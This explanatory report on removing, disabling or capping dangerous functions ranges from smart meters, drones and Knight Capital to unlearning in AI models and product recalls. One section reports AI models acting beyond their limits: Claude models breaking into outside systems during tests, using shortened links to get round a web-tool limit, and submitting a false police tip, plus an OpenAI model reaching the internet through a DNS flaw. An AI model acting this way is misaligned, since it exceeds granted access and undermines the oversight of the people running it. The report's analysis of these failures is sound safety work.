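A person checking a system needs reliable information from outside that system. If a utility clerk approves each disconnection by consulting a list of overdue accounts, an attacker who corrupts the billing records can get every disconnection approved. The clerk would need a second source, such as the bank's payment records.

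A German law of 2021 requires a technical supervisor to monitor driverless vehicles remotely, with the authority to stop a vehicle or authorise particular manoeuvres. That authority depends on the connection, because a supervisor who loses it can neither see the road nor stop the vehicle. Aniculaesei and colleagues tested a system that hands control to a remote operator when an onboard monitor detects trouble, and their design assumes a fast network with little delay. At the utility, a clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue of disconnections has only formal authority to refuse them.

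### How a cap reduces the proof needed elsewhere

A less harmful failure is allowed to happen more often, so it is easier to show that it is rare enough. Under aviation's targets, a cap that makes a catastrophic failure merely major cuts the failure-free testing required from 3 billion hours to 300,000 hours. The cap still needs strong evidence that it works, but it is usually much simpler than the function it limits. Schneider and colleagues apply the same idea to machine learning, using a simple supervisor as the last layer of defence.

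European drone rules turn this trade-off into a score. Operators use a method called SORA, short for specific operations risk assessment, for flights that are too risky for the basic rules but may not need the full certification that crewed aircraft go through. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted version 2.5 and left version 2.0 in force alongside it. (EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency.)

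Version 2.5, set out in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), starts with an "intrinsic ground risk class" from 1 to 10. The operator looks it up in a table, using the drone's size, maximum speed and the highest population density beneath the flight and its surrounding buffer zone. The operator subtracts points for measures such as a parachute. If the final score is above 7, the method no longer applies, and the operator has to change the flight or seek full certification.

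Suppose a company wants to fly parcels over a city district of 20,000 people per square kilometre, using a drone 4 metres across with a top speed of 40 metres a second. The initial score is 8, one point too high. The table below shows what happens if the company changes the drone or the route. It assumes that the company claims no points for other measures and that the drone will rarely meet crewed aircraft. The assurance level, from I to VI, determines how much the company has to prove.

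| Drone and area | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 40 m/s, city (20,000 per km²) | 8 | Outside the method | Full certification route |
| 2.5 m, 30 m/s, same city | 7 | VI | Type certificate from EASA |
| 4 m, 40 m/s, suburb (3,000 per km²) | 7 | VI | Type certificate from EASA |
| 2.5 m, 30 m/s, same suburb | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
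| 0.9 m, 20 m/s, same suburb | 5 | IV | Design verification report from EASA |
| 0.9 m, 20 m/s, large lots (300 per km²) | 4 | III | Designer's own statement may be enough |
| 4 m, 40 m/s, over ground closed to outsiders | 2 | II | Designer's own statement may be enough |

Each point represents roughly a tenfold change in risk. EASA's 2023 draft *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* gives the area in which a crash could kill people as 800 square metres for drones in the 4-metre drone's size band and 80 square metres for the next band down. At 20,000 people per square kilometre, 800 square metres contain 16 people on average. The 2.5-metre drone, which falls in the smaller band, would put an average of 0.24 people at risk over the suburb.

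SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If everyone in the crash area died, meeting that target would mean the large drone could lose control at most once in 16 million hours, and the smaller one over the suburb at most once in 240,000. These figures are pessimistic, since buildings protect many people and, according to the draft, its crash areas may be too large for some drones. But the ratio between them shows why a smaller drone over fewer people needs so much less evidence.

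Flying the large drone more slowly would not lower its initial score. EASA uses the highest speed that the designer says the drone can be commanded to reach, because a drone that is out of control may not stay slow. Buying another 4-metre drone with a top speed of 30 metres a second would not lower the initial score either, because a drone has to meet both the size limit and the speed limit to move down a band. But the company could calculate that drone's crash area and argue for a lower score.

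A parachute could take up to two points off, bringing the original city flight down to 6 and back within the method. To claim both points, the company would need EASA to have verified the parachute's design. The points for using a smaller, 2.5-metre drone need no such evidence, because they don't depend on a device working.

SORA excludes security, so the score does not cover an attacker who takes over the drone. The score for a single flight also would not reflect the risk of a bad update that grounds or crashes a whole fleet, though EASA advises operators who fly several drones at once to look for faults that could affect all of them.

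### When another function can do the same harm

A system's damage potential is the worst harm that its functions can cause, alone or together. Removing one function lowers the damage potential only if the remaining functions cannot cause as much harm.

Removing the meters' off command would leave five other functions that can black out all 5 million homes, so the worst case would not change. Removing the remote key change would not bring the damage down from €30 billion to €2.4 billion either. That reduction depends on the utility restoring the supply remotely, which an attacker could still prevent by disabling the meters with a malicious update or by using the supplier's login to change what the head-end sends.

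Removing one of several equivalent functions makes accidents less likely. If a bug in each of six such functions would cause a national blackout once in 600 years (an invented figure), the country would expect one blackout a century. With five functions, it would expect one every 120 years. Removing one protects much less against an attacker, who can switch to another function.

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory found a physical version of this problem while planning to connect a hydrogen plant to a nuclear power station. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Case Study of an Integrated Hydrogen Generation Plant* (Eggers, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team spent a week checking the design pipe by pipe for anything that could cause too much flow, too little flow or the wrong temperature. Too much steam could flow towards the hydrogen plant if a new bypass valve opened or if the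 power station's existing turbine valve closed. Removing remote control of the new valve would therefore still leave the turbine valve as a way to cause the excess flow, although the two valves endanger the reactor in different ways.

The team recommended separating the two plants' controls, including their data connections, so that the hydrogen plant's demand for heat could not change the demand for steam. Eggers and colleagues report that this separation would lower the risk of too much or too little flow and reduce the cybersecurity measures the project needed. It works better than securing one valve because it blocks a group of routes to the same harm.

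Similarly, under SORA, a small drone over empty land gets the lowest ground score but still needs assurance level VI if it flies in the busiest airspace. Making the drone smaller does not reduce what the operator has to prove, because the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft sets the level.

Designers should therefore look for a part that every route to the harm has to use, and remove or limit it. In the meters, that part is the physical switch.

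### The off-switch with a cap

Suppose the utility keeps the switch but caps disconnections at 1,000 an hour nationwide. The cap would barely affect normal work, since 100,000 disconnections a year is about 270 a day. If staff detect and stop an attack within 4 hours, it disconnects at most 4,000 homes. If each home is without power for 48 hours at a cost of €10 an hour, the total loss is at most 4,000 × 48 × €10, or €1.92 million.

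The switch saves €6 million a year, so it is worth keeping even with one attack every year. If the attacker can lift the cap, the loss returns to €2.4 billion.

| Option | Yearly benefit | Loss per attack | Net result with one attack a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with no cap | €6 million | €2.4 billion | –€2,394 million |
| Switch with a cap that holds | €6 million | €1.92 million | +€4.08 million |
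| Switch with a cap the attacker can lift | €6 million | €2.4 billion | –€2,394 million |
| No switch | None | None | 0 |

The result does not depend much on detection time. With one attack a year, staff could take up to 12.5 hours to stop it before the losses outweighed the savings. The cap also makes repairs by hand much easier if the attacker locks the utility out. If each electrician can restore 20 homes a day, 200 electricians could restore 4,000 homes in one day.

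The result is extremely sensitive to whether the cap holds. Let q be the chance that an attacker manages to lift it. The average loss per attack, in millions of euros, is then

(1 − q) × 1.92 + q × 2,400

With one attack a year, this stays below €6 million only if q is less than 0.0017, meaning that the cap fails in fewer than about one attack in 590. With one attack every ten years, the cap can fail in up to one attack in 41. The utility therefore needs much better evidence about the cap than about how often attacks will come.

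A cap that the head-end can change would not meet that standard. A better design might put a separate chip in each meter to control the switch. The chip would open the switch only with a signed permit, and a sealed device, separate from the head-end, would issue at most 1,000 permits an hour. Every disconnection would need a permit, including one triggered by a power limit or by a prepayment meter running out of credit. Nobody could update the chip or raise the device's limit over the network. An attacker would then have to steal the signing key, tamper with the device in person or find a flaw in the chip. Fixing a flaw in the chip would be expensive, because technicians would have to visit 5 million homes.

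The cap also leaves the attacker free to choose the victims. If a blackout of 5 million homes kills 100 people, one that hits 4,000 random homes would probably kill nobody. But an attacker with the utility's list of customers who depend on medical equipment could disconnect those homes first. The utility could prevent this by fitting meters without a switch in those homes. It would lose little by doing so, because it should rarely disconnect them anyway.

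If the utility can build the chip and show that the cap would still work after the loss of the head-end, it should keep the switch. Otherwise it should remove the switch and give up the €6 million a year.

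## Making sure a removed function is gone

If the utility decides to remove the off-switch, it could take the "disconnect" button off its clerks' screens, change a setting so that the meters ignore off commands, or buy meters with no switch inside. All three would look the same to a clerk, but the first two leave a working switch in 5 million homes that an attacker could try to use.

### Hidden, disabled and absent functions

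A function counts as dropped only if it is absent, rather than hidden or disabled. A hidden function still works, but ordinary users cannot reach it. A disabled function is still in the system, but a setting, a flag or a missing key stops it from running. An absent function lacks a part it needs, so nobody can perform it without putting that part back.

The Dutch decision on smart meters left the function absent from new meters but at best disabled in older ones, which kept their switches. How safe the older meters are depends on whether later software could re-enable those switches.

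Disabling the function is still often the sensible first step, because it is fast and cheap, it needs no home visits, and the owner can reverse it if it breaks something. But it is a mistake to then record the function as removed and stop monitoring it.

### Where to remove it

Designers can remove a function at four levels. The table applies them to the meters.

| Level | On the meters | What stays behind | What would bring the function back |
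|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the actuator or radio | No switch in the meter | Commands with nothing to act on | A visit to each home with new parts |
| Cut the connection | No network route from the head-end to the switch | A switch that works from the technician's port | A cable, a modem or a changed network setting |
| Delete the code | No program that opens the switch | The switch, and old copies of the program | An update, a rollback or a restored backup |
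| Withdraw permissions | No account may send the off command | The switch, the program and the connection | Anyone who can grant permissions |

Leaving out hardware is the strongest option because software cannot add it back. But designers have to check what the remaining hardware can do, not just what they use it for. An insulin pump that only sends dose records may contain a standard radio chip that can also receive. If so, the receiver is still present, and only the pump's software keeps it disabled.

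Removing a function at one level can also cause problems at another. If the manufacturer takes out the switch but keeps the code for it, the head-end may record a home as disconnected when it still has power. It is usually worth deleting the code as well.

### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of a dormant function coming back is from finance. In 2003, the American stockbroker Knight Capital stopped using Power Peg, a feature of the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but left the code on its servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what followed.

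Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the whole order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even once the customer's order was filled, but nobody noticed, because nobody was using it and Knight did not retest it.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

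On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which sent orders continuously. Staff trying to fix the problem then uninstalled the new code from the other seven servers, and Power Peg started running on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

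Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

A disabled function can become more dangerous with age. The program around it changes, and tests cover only what people use, so earlier evidence that it worked safely no longer applies. People also forget what its triggers did and reuse them. Rolling back to an earlier version, a normal response to a bad update, can restore whatever the update removed.

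The SEC put more weight on missing controls than on the dead code. It concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server, and that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. There is a good case for that emphasis, because a check on outgoing orders would have limited many accidents and deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented only this one. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data left over from a weekend drill. But deleting the code would have taken very little work, and it would have prevented this accident even with all the other controls missing.

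### Two procedures for finding what to remove

Dangerous leftovers of a removed function usually stay in a system because nobody has the job of looking for them. Two procedures assign that job.

The first is "least functionality", control CM-7 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the US standards agency. The organisation lists the capabilities essential to its mission and configures the system to provide only those. It also lists the functions, ports, protocols, software and services it prohibits or restricts. Optional enhancements add a regular review for anything unnecessary or insecure, and an "allow by exception" rule that lets only programs on an approved list run.

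An approved list is safer than a list of prohibitions because it also blocks anything nobody thought to prohibit. CM-7 is weak against dangerous functions because its review requires the organisation only to "disable or remove" what it finds. A team could comply fully by disabling a function like Power Peg and still have it on its servers.

The second procedure is design simplification, one of the principles of Cyber-Informed Engineering. It starts from the fact that off-the-shelf parts do more than the buyer needs. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, have engineers sort every capability of a component into three groups:

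- Expected capabilities are the ones the process needs.
- Redundant capabilities duplicate something that exists elsewhere. Some are deliberate backups, and the rest are surplus.
- Unused capabilities are present but play no part in operation.

Engineers keep a backup if safety, reliability or performance depends on it, and try to remove surplus and unused capabilities. Every feature that stays should trace to a written requirement, which may be a regulation. Features needed only for installation or maintenance should be disabled or removed during normal operation.

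Their example is a variable frequency drive, which saves energy by adjusting a motor's speed. Many newer drives need a software tool to configure them, so an attacker who compromises a maintenance contractor could change the settings. An engineer could instead choose a drive with small physical switches for its settings, or use a plain motor starter, which doesn't vary the speed. The starter removes the most functionality, but it also loses the energy savings. Lampe and Gold note that the physical switches are not foolproof either, though the owner can control who gets near them.

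When engineers cannot remove a feature, they tell the security team about it. The team can then raise an alarm whenever anything uses the feature. Such an alarm is unusually reliable because any use of an unused function is suspicious. Knight's 97 emails could have served as this kind of alarm. The team can also block the command at a network boundary, as Wright and Lampe suggest.

Wright and Lampe also ask what a system would lose with each simplification, such as a backup control or some of the information operators receive. For example, a utility that removed remote readings along with the off-switch would find it harder to tell which homes had lost power in a storm.

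### Removing unused code automatically

Large programs contain more unused code than people can review by hand, so debloating tools try to remove it automatically. A typical tool takes a program and a description of the features the user wants, works out which code those features need, and deletes the rest.

Researchers often measured the security benefit of removing code by counting "gadgets", short runs of instructions already in the program that an attacker can reuse. Someone who has found a way to hijack the program can chain gadgets together into an attack without adding any code, so fewer gadgets should mean fewer possible attacks.

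Michael Brown and Santosh Pande of Georgia Tech tested that assumption in *Is Less Really More?* (2019). They debloated programs in a range of realistic scenarios and examined the number and kinds of gadgets left. Some programs lost a large share of their gadgets but still had all the kinds an attacker would need. In some cases debloating added new gadgets useful to an attacker. This can happen because deleting code changes how the compiler arranges the remaining instructions, which creates new sequences. Brown and Pande proposed judging a debloated program by the quality of its remaining gadgets instead of their number.

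In a larger comparison, *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2024), Brown and colleagues ran ten tools on 20 programs. On programs of medium and high complexity, the tools produced a passable result only 22% of the time. Only 13% of all attempts produced a program that was both sound and robust, meaning it kept the wanted behaviour and did not fail badly when someone asked for a deleted feature. The tools typically did not significantly improve security or speed.

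These results count against automatic trimming as a general security measure, but much less against deleting one chosen function. Deleting the meter's disconnection code is meant to stop the meter from disconnecting homes, and a tester can check that directly. The experiments do show that removing 60% of the code is no evidence that a particular danger is gone. If the program still controls the switch, an attacker may also be able to assemble a disconnection command from leftover gadgets, which is another reason to remove the switch itself.

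### Why learned models are harder

In an ordinary program, an engineer can, with some work, find the code for a function and delete it. A learned model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted together. Most abilities depend on many weights, and the same weights contribute to many abilities, so no separate block of code can be deleted. Developers also lack a complete list of the model's functions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, whereas engineers specify a conventional system's functions in advance.

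Developers can remove an ability from a model by filtering the training data so that the model never learns the relevant material, or by training a finished model to "unlearn" it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "capability limitation". Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and withhold the tools or access it would need to act.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then attacked the models by training them further on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models protected by existing methods applied after the initial training. They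 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot fix a model that already exists. Its effect also depends on how good the filter is. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) that their filter reduced a model's advantage over guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction by only about a third.

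Unlearning is cheaper and works on existing models, but the evidence suggests that it mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. Che, Casper and colleagues found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. The two studies used different models and attacks, so 16 and 10,000 steps are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

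Deeb and Roger designed a sharper test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained a model on some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned, then tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first group. If unlearning had removed the facts, the retraining should not have helped. But the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had disabled the function, in the sense used for the meters, rather than removed it.

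O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information they had never learned if it was supplied to them, for instance by a search tool. Filtering therefore protects much better when the model also has no way to look things up.

Withholding access works best against harmful actions. A model with no connection to a valve cannot open it, however much it knows about valves, and engineers can check the connection by ordinary means. Withholding access does little about harmful knowledge, because a model that can only write text can still explain a poison to a reader. It is also the easiest of the three to reverse, because someone only has to reconnect the tool.

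### Two laboratories cut off the internet

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers removed live internet access from some of their own work. Both had already learned that a system described as offline may still be connected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the first case, four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

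It was also difficult to find out how often this had happened. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have had access, and found three incidents. It relied on an AI agent for this search because of the number of transcripts and because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed some other transcripts that involved access, and the fourth incident was among them. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million that stood out, and found no other case as serious.

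A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behaviour on ordinary websites. Models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted real forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool.

The last of these is an example of a limit that covers the wrong thing. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that some of Anthropic's tools for fetching web pages accept only addresses below a certain length. A long address can carry commands to the server that receives it, so the limit helps to block some attacks. But a shortened link passes the check and leads to the long address, so it has the same effect.

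Lists of forbidden actions failed in a similar way. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model working through example tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. A list of approved actions, as in CM-7, would have blocked form submission unless someone had added it.

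Anthropic had already cut live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. In October it extended the cut to all its internal evaluations, until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that it dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Developers compare their models using public web search tests, which run on the live internet by default, so Anthropic probably gave up some of these comparisons. Offline tests will also reveal less about how the models behave online, where customers will use them. The report announced no change to web access in customer products.

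OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to the summary in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI no longer connects training environments for frontier models to the live internet and uses several layers of isolation to keep them separate. OpenAI had rebuilt its research systems after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concluded that a sandbox alone could not contain highly capable models.

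The isolation has already failed once, on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It can now halt a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is a sensible safeguard in case the removal fails again, because cutting a connection does not make the model less able to use any route that remains.

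In August, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figures. After the July incident, it had paused model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also expects its wider safety process to slow releases. Once a model moves from training to use by staff, staff can give it broader access to the internet and internal systems. The company then relies more on monitoring and on the model's own training.

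Both laboratories have cut the internet connection in particular settings, but neither has removed the models' ability to use the internet. The models can still go online wherever someone provides a connection.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer signing off on a removal can work through five points. The first two follow the structure of a safety case, which Lee and colleagues describe as a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting them.

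1. **The claim of absence.** It should name the effect that is now impossible, the units and versions it covers, and the level at which the designers removed the function. "Remote disconnection is not enabled" is too weak. "Nothing sent over the network can cut the supply at any meter of this model, because the meter contains no switch" is something a reviewer can check. Lampe (2024), in *On the Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, suggests deriving such statements from misuse scenarios, as requirements for what the system must be designed not to do.

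2. **The evidence.** The reviewer should see parts lists, opened units and a comparison of the installed software with the approved version. It matters whether the evidence covers every unit, since Knight's seven correct servers proved nothing about the eighth. If the utility opens 300 randomly chosen meters and finds no switch in any, the rule of three supports only the claim that fewer than 1% have one. In a fleet of 5 million, that still allows 50,000. Getting the limit down to 4,000 homes would take 3,750 meters. Software is easier to check, because the head-end can ask every meter for its version, provided that a compromised meter cannot give a false answer.

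3. **Tests that try to invoke the function.** Testers should send the old command and set the old flag, with the access an intruder might have. They should repeat this after a rollback, a factory reset and a restored backup. They should also try every other route to the same effect, such as a power limit of zero on a meter that is supposed to have lost its off command. With a learned model, they should retrain it on related material, as Deeb and Roger did, and supply the missing information directly. If nothing happens, that is strong evidence when the hardware is gone and much weaker evidence when only a setting has changed.

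4. **Control of later updates.** Lampe asks whether an update makes all the changes it promises and no others. One way to enforce this is an automatic check that rejects any new version containing the removed code, plus a second person who confirms that the update reached every unit. Spare parts and replacement models need the same check, because a supplier may have put the switch back. Owners of AI applications face a harder version of the problem. Lee and colleagues note that an outside company often maintains the underlying model and may change it without the owner's control, so the owner should repeat the tests after each change and fix the model version where the contract allows.

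5. **The conditions for reconsidering.** The record should state why the function went, who may bring it back, and what evidence they would need. It is best to write this down before anyone has a commercial reason to want the function again. Anthropic's condition for restoring internet access is a useful start, but "reliably" leaves a lot of room. A stricter version would name the behaviours, the share that monitoring must catch, and who outside the project checks the result. If the utility later wants its switch back, it should treat the switch as a new function and estimate the damage again, because the fleet, the attackers and the rest of the software will all have changed.

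## What happened when functions were withdrawn, limited or kept

Companies and regulators often decide whether to withdraw, limit or keep a dangerous function only after it has reached the public. By then they may have to answer to people it has harmed, and they rarely have figures as clear as the invented ones in the electricity meter example. The table outlines six such decisions.

| Function | Its use | Harm | Decision |
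|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops | Saved a few seconds at quiet junctions | No known crashes | Withdrawn, 2022 |
| Medtronic's remote insulin doses | Discreet doses at meals | No reported injuries | Withdrawn, 2021 |
| Cruise's pull-over after a collision | Cleared the road | Dragged a pedestrian | Limited, 2023 |
| Boeing's MCAS | Made the controls heavier near a stall | Contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people | Limited, 2020 |
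| Emergency braking on Uber's test car | Protected people in the car's path | A pedestrian died while it was suppressed | Partly restored after the crash |
| Remote access to electric buses | Updates and fault diagnosis | Could affect many buses at once | Still contested |

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to customers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta. The update let a car roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) an hour. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could do this only if the driver had switched the feature on, the car was already moving slowly enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. The car also needed a good view and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

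The speed cap limited the harm from any single mistake, but the conditions about visibility and other road users depended on the car's own perception, which could miss a cyclist.

Tesla discussed the rolling-stop function with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, on 10 and 19 January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars, using an update it planned to start sending in early February. It knew of no crashes or injuries from 15 months of use, but this is weak evidence of safety without a count of the rolling stops the cars had made.

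The rolling-stop function was easy to give up because a full stop takes a few seconds and the law already required one. Restricting the function to lower speeds would not have solved the problem, because rolling through a stop sign is illegal at any speed.

A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the Beta software. Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections again included failing to stop completely. The two recalls may concern different faults, since the first was about a feature Tesla had built deliberately and the second covered the software's behaviour at intersections more widely. In either case, testers have to observe whether the cars stop to confirm that rolling stops are gone.

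### Medtronic's remote controllers

Medtronic, a medical device company, sold a remote controller for some of its insulin pumps. Medtronic (2018) compares it to a key fob and explains that it let wearers take a dose at mealtimes without touching the pump. The company distributed the controllers from August 1999 to July 2018, and FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps* puts the number recalled in the United States at 31,310. (The FDA is the US regulator of medical devices.)

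In May 2018 an outside security researcher reported that someone nearby could record the controller's radio signal while the wearer was taking a dose and replay it later to make the pump deliver a second dose. This could cause dangerously low blood sugar. Replaying a signal that suspended delivery could cause dangerously high blood sugar.

Medtronic listed six conditions for an attack, which makes it sound unlikely:

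1. The wearer has switched on the pump's remote option, which is off by default.
2. The wearer has registered a controller with the pump.
3. The wearer has switched on the quick-dose setting and chosen a dose size.
4. The attacker is nearby with recording equipment during a remote dose.
5. The attacker is nearby again to play the signal back.
6. The wearer ignores the pump's alerts.

The first three are things a wearer does to use the controller, so they protect only people who don't use it. The sixth depends on the wearer, who may be asleep. For someone who uses the controller regularly, the main obstacle to an attack is that the attacker has to come close twice. This also makes the potential damage far smaller than with the electricity meters, because an attacker cannot reach every pump from one place.

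In August 2018 Medtronic advised wearers to disable the remote option whenever they were not using it, but sent this advice only to people whose pumps were under warranty. A replayed signal does nothing while the option is off. However, following the advice meant going through the pump's menus before and after each remote dose, when the remote is meant to save pressing buttons, so many people probably left the option on.

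The FDA put the recall in its most serious class in November 2019. In September 2021 Medtronic went further with its *Urgent Medical Device Recall*, which concludes that the potential risks outweigh the benefits and tells anyone who still has a controller to stop using it, disable the option and return the controller. The company had received no reports of injuries.

Medtronic also said that the 2021 notice raised no new issues and that its information about the risk had not changed. The controllers' benefit may have shrunk, since Medtronic no longer made them and fewer people were likely to be using them. Even so, much the same reasoning could have justified withdrawing them in 2018.

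After a wearer returns the controller, the pump can still receive commands if its settings allow it, so a recorded signal would presumably still work unless the wearer had also turned the function off in the pump's menus. Medtronic depended on each wearer to do this, whereas Tesla could disable its function with an update.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its software had two main responses to a collision, staying where it was or pulling over out of traffic, based on who was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how serious the impact seemed.

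According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed put. Autoblog (2023) reports that the car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

Cruise kept the manoeuvre and changed the software that decides when to use it. Cruise says that with the update, the car would have stayed still on that occasion. If the company had removed the manoeuvre and made its cars stay put after every collision, the software would not have needed to judge what a car had hit. But cars would then have stopped in traffic after even minor collisions, and the city's fire department was already complaining about robotaxis in its way.

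How sure should a car be before it moves? Let *p* be the chance that someone is under it, D the harm from dragging that person, and S the harm from staying put when nobody is there. Pulling over is better only if *p*D is less than (1 − *p*)S, which means

*p* < S / (S + D)

If dragging someone is 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane (an invented figure), *p*, the chance that the software is wrong when it judges the way clear, has to be below about one in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take about 3,000 collisions in which the software judged the way clear and was never wrong. Cruise's recall covered 950 units of its driving software, so gathering that evidence would take an unacceptable number of collisions, about three per car.

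Cruise instead relied on past driving data and extensive simulation. Its review took three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. The limit is also weakened by the fact that the update changed the same subsystem that had misread the collision. A more independent limit would keep the car still until a person had checked around it. The car would block lanes for longer, but the decision to move would no longer depend on how the software interpreted the crash.

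Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, after California regulators acted against it. When it filed the recall on 7 November, it had installed the update only in human-supervised test cars, so there is no evidence from the recall of how the limited version performed without supervision. NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The update changed how the cars behaved after a collision, so it could not settle that wider question.

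### How MCAS gained authority

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. US rules require aircraft to be designed so that the pilot has to pull harder on the control column as this "angle of attack" increases. In some conditions, Boeing's 737 MAX met this requirement only with the help of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

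The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. Boeing first designed it to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds too and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees.

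That is about four times as much movement, but the danger increased by more than that, because MCAS could act repeatedly. It also relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave a faulty reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The crash killed 189 people. A similar Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

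An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some supporting documents such as the preliminary safety assessment, to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports a similar finding by the US transport department's inspector general. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had watched the new version during flight tests. The committee accepted that some communications mentioned the change but found that MCAS was never emphasized.

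One reason was how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013 employees planned to present it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim function, because calling MCAS new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The committee considers the description technically accurate but says it helped obscure that the function was new to commercial aircraft. None of the 88 "issue papers" written on features of the 737 MAX during certification was specifically about MCAS.

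On 30 March 2016, the day senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

Boeing also had warnings from its own staff. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in its design documents, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but never reported the test result to the FAA because no specific rule required it to. In December 2015, an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether one failed sensor could mislead MCAS. Six months later, a colleague answered a similar question by saying that MCAS would shut down at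 once if its data were faulty, but it kept operating in both crashes.

Boeing had already built a more limited MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. A pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

### The proposal to remove MCAS

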